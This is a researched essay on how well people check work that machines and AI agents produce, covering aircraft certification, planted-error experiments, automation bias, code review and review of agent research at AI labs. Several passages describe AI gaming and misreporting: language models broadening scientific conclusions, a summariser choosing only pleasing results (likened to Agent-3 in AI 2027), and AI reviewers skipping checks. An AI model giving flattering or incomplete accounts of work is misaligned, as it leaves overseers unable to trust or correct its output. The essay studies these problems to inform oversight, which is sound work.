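Boeing still cannot approve a whole new model by itself. In October 2026 it was waiting for the FAA to certify the 737 MAX 10, the longest version of the aircraft. Ostrower's *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* reported that the two had held their final meeting and that approval could come within a week.

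Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate confirming that it is safe to fly. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began doing the final checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates for both aircraft again.

The weekly turns gave the FAA its own results to compare with Boeing's, which it had lacked with MCAS. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and may have taken more care than usual. Occasional unannounced checks would be a better test of how they work now that the trial is over.

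Bryan Bedford, the FAA's current head, says government inspectors will now be able to spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. That would be the right time to look for a fault like the missing bolts, because the cabin wall covers that area by the final check.

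## Experiments on people who check papers, scans and summaries

Nobody knows how many of Cigna's refusals or Utah's warrants were wrong, so nobody can say what share of the mistakes a careful reader would have caught. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors and counting how many their subjects find. The subjects usually look at the work but still miss many of the errors.

### Nine errors in a medical paper

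The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, tested its own peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise its editors on which papers to publish. Schroter, Black and colleagues analysed the results for 607 of them in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). The researchers took three published papers about clinical trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. One major error was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

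Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29 per cent. They had three weeks and knew the paper was part of a study. They were unpaid, which may have reduced their effort.

The count probably understates what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. A reviewer from an earlier *BMJ* test wrote to Times Higher Education to say they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. But this can't explain the whole result, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40 per cent of them reported the biased allocation of patients, compared with more than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection.

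Training made a small difference. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop after the first paper, another received a self-study package and a third got nothing. Two to three months later, the self-study group found an average of 3.14 errors in the second paper, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. By the third paper, about six months after that, the advantage was small enough to be chance. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve. Only one of the ten trials in Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* measured how many errors reviewers found. In that one, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7.

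Adding reviewers could help more than training them. If each has a 29 per cent chance of finding any given error, and they work independently, two reviewers would find 49 per cent of errors and three would find 64 per cent. It would take nine to reach 95 per cent. Real reviewers would do worse, because they tend to miss the same subtle errors.

### Why people miss rare errors

All the *BMJ*'s test papers were full of mistakes, but in most checking jobs faults are rare, which makes each one harder to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota,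 2025).

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on specialists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Even with the additions, only about one scan in a hundred showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

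The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were all visible. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since people in a laboratory know they are being tested. But Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

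Some kinds of error are also much rarer than others. In Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a reviewer who catches ordinary bugs every day could still miss a rare act of sabotage.

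### What happens when the work gets better

Suppose someone checks 1,000 pieces of work a week and misses errors at the same rates as the radiologists. The table shows what happens when the person or machine producing the work becomes much more reliable, and then much faster.

| Producer | Pieces a week | Faulty pieces | Share missed | Faulty pieces approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 1,000 | 500 | 12% | 60 |
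| Reliable | 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Reliable and 20 times faster | 20,000 | 200 | 30% | 60 |

At the same speed, the reliable producer gets 3 faulty pieces past the reviewer instead of 60. But each remaining error is two and a half times as likely to pass, so a twentyfold increase in output brings the number of faulty pieces getting through back to 60. If the reviewer had kept missing only 12 per cent, it would have taken a fiftyfold increase. The last row also makes the generous assumption that the reviewer can read 20,000 pieces as carefully as 1,000.

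*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example in which a government agency receives three times as many applications and better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. The calculation uses only the volume and the error rate, so any loss of attention would increase harmful approvals further.

The reviewer also gets less for the effort when the producer is reliable, because 1,000 readings catch only seven errors, compared with 440 for the unreliable producer. If errors are rare enough, a reviewer may reasonably ask whether to keep reading. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this choice by giving AI reviewers financial statements to check that another AI had drafted. Checking all nine lines of a statement took 27 minutes of notional time, and missing an error carried a penalty of ten hours. Full checking therefore saves time only if more than 27/600, or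 4.5 per cent, of the statements contain an error. When the experimenters told reviewers that the true rate was 2 per cent, three in four checked nothing.

On those terms, skipping the full check is reasonable. Leaving a statement unread loses the reviewer 12 minutes on average, less than half the time it takes to read it. But the experimenters told the AI reviewers the true error rate. A human reviewer usually has to learn it by reading, so one who stops reading because errors are rare will not find out when they become common.

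### Remedies for missed errors

Psychologists have two main explanations for the effect. When targets are rare, people give up the search sooner, and they are also less willing to call a doubtful item a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) add mind wandering as a third explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter 1,420 times, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

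*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures that do not cure the effect, including making people slow down and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they have not looked at yet. These failures support the Utah researchers' doubts about a minimum review time for warrants.

Planting known targets works better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 images, only a tenth of which contained one. Students found more of the original Ts when the researchers mixed in extra images with a T, or inserted a batch in the middle, and told students after each extra image whether it had contained one. When other students had to look for either a T or an O, they improved mainly at finding the letter the researchers had planted more often. Airport scanners in many countries already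 project fake weapons into images of passengers' bags, mostly to train and monitor staff. If the same holds outside the laboratory, planted errors will help reviewers find only real errors of a similar kind, so an organisation needs to know roughly which kinds of error it is worried about.

Kunar and colleagues tried to motivate people instead. They falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40 per cent of the cancers in a set of mammograms, when most people missed 20 per cent. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a cancer without getting better at recognising one. Stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters, but not those searching for cancers.

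Asking several people and going with the majority can produce more misses than relying on one person. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examined people who label images. When only a tenth of the images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining their judgements raised the miss rate. If each person independently misses 60 per cent of targets, a majority vote of seven people will miss 71 per cent. If a single "yes" triggers a second look, the seven will miss only about 3 per cent, but someone then has to deal with all their false alarms.

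All these experiments involve pictures. Reading code or a legal document takes longer and requires more reasoning, so the percentages may be quite different there.

### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead someone to accept wrong advice or overlook a problem the machine did not flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. With each scan, they saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from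 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes contained a defect that produced no error message. Participants who missed these silent defects were often very confident. Some had run general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others had seen evidence of it but misread it.

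A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington ran three studies of people checking what AI agents had done. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, people missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then built a display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident in their answers, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that asked its staff whether they liked the new display would probably conclude that oversight had improved.

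*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI system had passed to humans because its confidence was low. The AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people its top two answers made them more accurate on the 46 but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76, where human help was most needed.

People defer to AI more when checking is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. Explanations can make people rely on AI even more, but according to research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews, they reduce reliance when they make checking an answer easier than working it out. For example, a reader can look up a page number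 beside a quotation in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph on why the quotation must be genuine doesn't make it easier to check. Having people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer also helps, but it takes nearly as long as doing the work without AI, so it would suit a sample of the work better than all of it.

### What summaries leave out

OpenBrain's staff would have too much research to read in full, so they would need summaries thousands of times shorter than the work. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries broadened a conclusion by turning a finding about the people in a study into one about people in general, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a finding into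 a recommendation.

One original, for instance, reported that two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added the word "safe".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, first after a simple request and then after a request that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

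| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude, and Peters and Chin-Yee could only guess why. A setting that makes a model's output less random reduced the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts' summaries.

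The test is strict, since it counts "lowers the risk" as broader than "lowered the risk", and many readers would not be misled by that. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They tested the last of their models in March 2025, so the percentages do not describe the models in use in late 2026. Greater general ability does not guarantee more careful summaries, because most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) deals with a related weakness, in which a model's effort to be helpful overrides its caution about cause and effect.

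### Losing detail and pleasing the reader

Readers can allow for what an honest writer has to leave out of a summary, but a summary is more dangerous when its writer tries to please them by leaving out what they would rather not hear.

Suppose a team runs twenty experiments in a week and half of them fail. The manager wants a one-page summary, which has room for five. An honest writer picks the five most important, probably including some failures. A writer who has noticed that the manager likes good news picks five successes. Every sentence in that writer's summary may be true, but the manager will think the week went well, and more pages from the same writer won't correct this impression.

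A small spot check will probably find a failed experiment. If the manager picks three of the twenty experiments at random and reads the full results, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one failed. The check works only if the manager can understand the results and the writer has not altered them, and neither is certain at OpenBrain.

Peters and Chin-Yee's figures give a rough way to tell the two apart. Careless shortening should make some conclusions too narrow and others too broad. Claude 2 broadened 10 of 200 conclusions and narrowed 13, which looks like ordinary imprecision. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of 100 and narrowed 3. Shortening does favour broad claims, because qualifications are easy to cut, but Claude 2 had to shorten its texts too. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that training models on people's ratings may have caused the imbalance, if the raters preferred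 confident answers that seemed widely useful. If they are right, the models learned to please readers without anyone intending it, much like Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, which makes dull experiments look exciting.

### From the laboratory to the office

Most people in these experiments worked alone for an hour or two on a task that had no consequences for them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In many of the nine, the subjects were online workers who earn more by finishing quickly, or specialists doing unfamiliar tasks. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their own job. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice.

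A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers compared notes by doctors who had its help with notes by doctors who did not, and could barely tell them apart. This is encouraging, though the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessments were good. These doctors also took histories and examined patients themselves, so they had something to compare the assessments with. According to former colleagues, Cigna's doctors had only what the software sent them.

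People in organisations could be better at checking than volunteers working alone, because they have colleagues and records to consult. A colleague may remember that a similar result turned out to be wrong, or raise a doubt in casual conversation. But colleagues can also give each other false confidence, as they did at GMAC and Boeing.

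## Code review in software teams since AI began writing the code

Programmers have formally inspected each other's code since the 1970s. AI now writes much of the code, but at most companies a person still has to approve it. Code review websites record who submitted each change, who commented on it and when someone approved it. In 2026, two groups of economists used such records to study what happens when writing code speeds up but people still have to check it.

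### From a pull request to a release

A software team keeps a program's code in a repository, a shared store that holds every earlier version. To fix a fault, a programmer makes a separate copy, called a branch, and saves changes to it in steps called commits. The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main version. Colleagues see the old and new lines side by side and can comment, ask for revisions or approve. Automatic tests usually run in the meantime. After approval, someone merges the branch into the main version, which the team later packages as a release for users.

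*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of AI coding tool. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Supervised agents edit whole files while the programmer watches. Independent agents take a written task, work alone on a remote computer and submit a finished pull request, so the reviewer may be the first person to look at the code.

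### Waiting or reading less

Suppose a team opens 20 pull requests a day and spends ten hours a day reviewing them, or 30 minutes each. If AI raises the number to 27 and reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each, the backlog grows by seven a day and reaches 140 after four working weeks. To review all 27 in the same ten hours, they must cut the time for each to about 22 minutes.

If the review queue keeps growing, the team eventually has to spend more hours on review, submit fewer changes or read each one less closely. The first two have obvious drawbacks, but the harm from reading less closely may not appear for months.

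At &above, a company that builds AI for businesses, a project used to have three or four pull requests open at a time and now has more than 20. Josh King, the company's chief technology officer, told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that review is now about half of a developer's job.

Figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, suggest that some teams read code less closely. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the company's 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests and the average pull request was 154 per cent larger. Review time rose by 91 per cent. If that is the time per pull request, reviewers had about a quarter less time per line. Bug counts rose by 9 per cent. But heavy users of AI may differ from other teams in other ways, and review time of this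 kind usually includes hours when nobody is reading.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, by combining public activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used its AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because developers who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 might have been using it privately.

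The table shows how much each kind of tool raised a developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column gives the sum of these effects relative to output before any AI.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
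| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

Line counts overstate the change because AI agents tend to write wordy code. The gap between 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases is harder to dismiss.

Developers might adopt a new tool as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two products that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23 per cent. Timing could therefore explain some, but not most, of the 109 per cent rise with supervised agents.

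The study covers only public repositories, and the developers in it adopted their tools by December 2025, so it does not include today's stronger agents. It also does not measure review separately from the other work between a pull request and a release, when people test the software, fit changes together and decide whether there is anything worth releasing.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

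The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious firm changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Taxis and drivers have an elasticity near zero, because a firm with ten drivers gains almost nothing from an eleventh car. With an elasticity of 0.25, if human effort became 10 per cent more expensive relative to AI output, the firm would shift its mix by about 2.5 per cent.

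Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines what the previous one produced with human effort. If *A* times as much work arrives from the previous stage and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The power of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. The 0.75 means a 1 per cent increase in arriving work initially raises output by 0.75 per cent. Demirer and colleagues chose both values to fit the autocomplete results.

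If reviewers receive twice as many changes, *A*⁻³ is one eighth, the bracketed term is 0.344, and output is 1.43 times its previous level. The next table compares this with the result for an elasticity of 1, at which extra code would make up for missing human effort much more easily.

| Work arriving | Output, elasticity 0.25 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.43 times | 1.68 times |
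| 10 times as much | 1.59 times | 5.62 times |
| Unlimited | 1.59 times | Unlimited |

At 0.25, going from ten times as much code to an unlimited amount gains almost nothing. The model has five steps between lines of code and releases, and the loss repeats at each one. After all five, unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent.

Supervised agents raised them by 20 per cent. They can do this because they also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. The limit can therefore move as tools take over more of the work. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI in software engineering* asks whether the fall-off is a fundamental limit or whether companies have not adapted yet. The 0.25 figure doesn't settle this, because it comes from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and worked in the usual way.

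### Longer queues and more comments

Chen and Stratton (2026), two Harvard economists, studied code review in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* by comparing firms before and after they adopted AI. They used records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering work for its customers. The paper's November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) describes its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

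After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose 44 per cent and pull requests 35.7 per cent. Completed tasks rose only 13.7 per cent, which Chen and Stratton call a borderline result. Pull requests waited 59.9 per cent longer for a reviewer, and once a reviewer had started, approval took 58.5 per cent longer.

Comments per change rose by 38.6 per cent. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton also found that reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. If reviewers had rubber-stamped the extra work, comments should have become rarer and approvals faster.

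Firms moved people from writing code to checking it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 per cent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 per cent. Review effort grew almost exactly as fast as the amount of code, so the effort per line would be unchanged. The Faros figures imply that effort per line fell by a quarter, but Chen and Stratton's comparison is better because they followed the same firms over time.

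A higher average number of comments does not rule out rubber-stamping of some changes. If ten changes used to get two comments each, and now five get six comments and five get none, the average has risen from two to three even though half the changes get no comments. Woodruff gives no figure for approvals without comment, which would help to show whether this happened. Some of the comments also come from AI review tools, which 79.1 per cent of the firms had adopted, though people still did most of the reviewing.

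Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Because there were over a third more pull requests, this could mean fewer reported bugs per change. But people report only the faults they notice, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

Hiring would not shorten the queues quickly, because review is limited by reviewers' skill as well as their time. In 82.8 per cent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, which a new employee would need time to learn.

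Woodruff had written earlier that week that most teams flooded with AI code rubber-stamp it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff still cautions that firms that pay to have their engineering measured are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed did mention outages from AI-written code, after which that engineer's company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code.

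### How well reviewers understand the code

Jellyfish's records cover how long reviews took, but not how much the reviewers understood. LeadDev asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about reviewers' understanding for a report that CodeRabbit sponsored. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers are overwhelmed.

In the survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, according to the technology news site VentureBeat (Kerner, 2026). But 82 per cent said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, so AI usually adds to human review rather than replacing it. Respondents may be overstating this, just as Utah judges seem to overestimate the time they spend on warrants.

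Only 26 per cent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58 per cent said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11 per cent mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. A reviewer who knows what a change is for can reject a feature nobody wants, but could easily miss a fault that produces no error message. 18 per cent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system.

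Among those surveyed, 74 per cent said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms but not faults the tool missed. An agent that misunderstood the task when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when reviewing the code. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst, told Kerner that the agent that wrote the code should not be the last to check it.

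LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Nearly half of respondents chose the person who requested the change, though that person may never have seen the code.

### Slow approval and careful reading

Woodruff believes that human reviewers are the reason pull requests rose by 35.7 per cent but completed tasks by only 13.7 per cent. On this view, reviewers catch bad code and send it back, so slow delivery is a sign that review still works. The extra comments and revisions support this.

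Delay alone does not measure how much attention a reviewer gave the code. A pull request can wait three days and then get thirty seconds of attention, just as a warrant application in Utah could wait unopened. Chen and Stratton separate the wait from the review, but the review period may still include hours when the author is revising the code and the reviewer is doing something else.

Jellyfish has offered other explanations for why faster coding might not lead to more finished work, and none of them depends on reviewers catching anything. Teams may be waiting for design decisions or for other departments. They may spend the time they save on better tests or more complicated tasks, or use AI mainly for minor repairs because they consider it risky.

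There may also be little demand for more releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 per cent. Developers may reasonably decide that another release is not worth the effort.

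The stable number of bug reports is better evidence that review held up, at least for faults that users notice. Comparing defects in closely read changes with defects in quickly approved ones would be better still, but few companies could do it. In the LeadDev survey, 22 per cent of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24 per cent said theirs track nothing about code review.

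### Whether people should keep reading every line

Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents now read, test and repair software well enough that quality control no longer needs human review.

A company that dropped human review could rely on automatic tests before the merge, one or more AI reviewers, and monitoring after release. It could also ask for computer-checked proofs of some properties. Monitoring works best when the company releases a change gradually. If it gives a new version to 10,000 of its million users, and a fault crashes the program for one user in a thousand, about ten crashes appear in the logs, and software can restore the old version within minutes. A human reader might have missed the fault, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the errors planted in the papers they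 were given.

But a flaw that lets an attacker read other people's messages causes no crashes, and restoring the old version does not bring back data that the new one deleted. Tests can also miss flaws if an agent writes them together with the code, because both can contain the same wrong idea of what the program should do.

Some companies already use risk to decide which changes a person must review. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must have their work reviewed by a person until their record improves. Gill would have an engineer responsible for the area review changes to payments, access rights or databases. Gill has a product to sell, but this approach is sensible if the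 company can tell in advance which changes are risky. In the survey, however, 68 per cent said their reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look.

A Place for Mom, an American company that helps families find care for elderly relatives, puts changes to one of its platforms through ten stages of review by AI agents. In ten months its team opened 3,478 pull requests, about 16 per working day, and merged 81 per cent of them, according to AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents. The merge rate does not measure how many faults got through.

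People who want to keep human review often worry more about losing understanding of the code than about missing bugs. Built In's *96 Percent of Developers Don’t Trust AI-Generated Code. What Now?* says that a person has to understand what every new line of AI-written code does and verify that it does no harm. Woodruff argues that a company's ability to review depends on how many of its people understand each part of the system. If they stop reading the code, fewer of them will be able to judge the next change or repair the system when the AI cannot.

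The earlier move away from machine code is a weak precedent for no longer reading AI-written code, because compilers follow fixed rules, whereas an AI agent can misinterpret a request. People could keep some of their understanding by reading designs and a sample of the code. How much understanding they need also depends on the software. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that a developer working alone on a program without users has a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application.

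Companies have a strong financial reason to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of software output up to 2031, output rises by 57.8 per cent and levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4 per cent if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff expects managers to respond by setting targets for approval times. A team can meet these targets by making changes easier to read or by not reading them, and a manager who sees only approval times could not tell which.

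None of these studies compares similar teams with and without human review, so they cannot settle whether review is still worth the delay. A company could test this by randomly choosing half of its low-risk changes to skip human review, then counting the faults in both halves six months later. It would also have to ask its engineers how the new code works, because fault counts would not show whether anyone still understood it.

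## Review of AI-produced research inside AI companies in 2026

The software firms that Chen and Stratton studied had about a third more pull requests to review after adopting AI agents. AI companies face a much larger increase, because most OpenAI researchers now run several agents at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much work their agents do, but it is harder to find out how much of that work anyone reads.

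### How much the agents do

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may be due to the researchers, because the mix of tasks changed and they may have learned which ones to hand over.

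The frontier is "jagged" because agents do much better at some kinds of work than at others. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, the long computation that produces a model, but at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A researcher who asks for four pieces of serving code can expect only one to work and has to find out which, so approving all four unread would soon cause trouble. The temptation to stop checking is stronger when agents monitor training runs, since they succeed about four times out of five. Even so, one failure in five should be frequent enough to keep a reviewer alert, unlike the much rarer cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic.

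For a September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured agents' success partly by having an AI classifier judge whether they had done what researchers asked, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A human reviewer would probably struggle to judge many of the omitted tasks too, so the success rates mostly describe work that is easier to check.

### From dollars to days of reading

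The median researcher at OpenAI used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the list prices outside customers pay. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. The growth in the median fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI.

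If a million input tokens cost $5 and a million output tokens cost $25, and half of the money goes to each, $2,400 buys 240 million input tokens and 48 million output tokens. The input is mostly files, instructions and the agent's own earlier steps, which it reads repeatedly, so a reviewer can ignore most of it. Much of the output is reasoning. If the agent writes eight reasoning tokens for every token of finished text, the ratio Dean assumed for 2024, the output contains about 5.3 million tokens of finished text. A person can read 160,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.

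| Material from one researcher's agents in one day | Tokens | Days of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Everything they read and wrote | 288 million | 1,800 |
| Everything they wrote | 48 million | 300 |
| What they wrote, without the reasoning | 5.3 million | 33 |

The true figures could easily be several times higher or lower, because the prices, the even split and the ratio are all assumptions. Much of the 5.3 million would also be abandoned drafts and test results that nobody needs to see.

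Still, on these assumptions a researcher would need more than six working weeks to read what their agents finish in a day. By Dean's guess for 2024, the reading would have taken four and a half hours, and in the scenario's mid-2027 it would take nearly 7,000 days. If usage kept doubling every month, OpenAI would reach the scenario's level in less than eight months, around June 2027, almost exactly when the scenario does, though the match is partly luck. At the assumed prices, this much AI would cost about $500,000 a day for each researcher, so usage can hardly keep doubling for that long unless tokens become far cheaper.

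The workload looks more manageable when measured in hours. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who did nothing but review would have 84 minutes for each of those workdays, whereas Jeffrey Stephan had about a minute for each document at GMAC. But an agent can produce far more in eight hours than a person can, so 84 minutes might be enough to review only a small part of the output.

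### Who reads the work

According to OpenAI's September post, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They could do all of this from summaries, much as OpenBrain's staff give broad feedback in the summer of 2027.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's researchers also look at work in progress. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and someone who corrects an agent partway through has seen at least part of what it was doing. But the September post contains no figure for how much of the agents' code people read, or how many experiments they check before relying on the results.

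OpenAI's staff also seem to ask each other for less technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of questions in one of the main internal support channels also fell. Researchers benefit from getting an immediate answer from an agent, but the staff who used to answer these questions heard about everyone's problems and could notice when three projects had the same fault. If agents now repair each fault separately, a shared fault is easier to miss.

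Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* observes that the company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work while remaining responsible for it. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

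The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy it. An engineer who doesn't read the code in such a case has to rely on Claude's account of the fault and the tests, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's description of MCAS.

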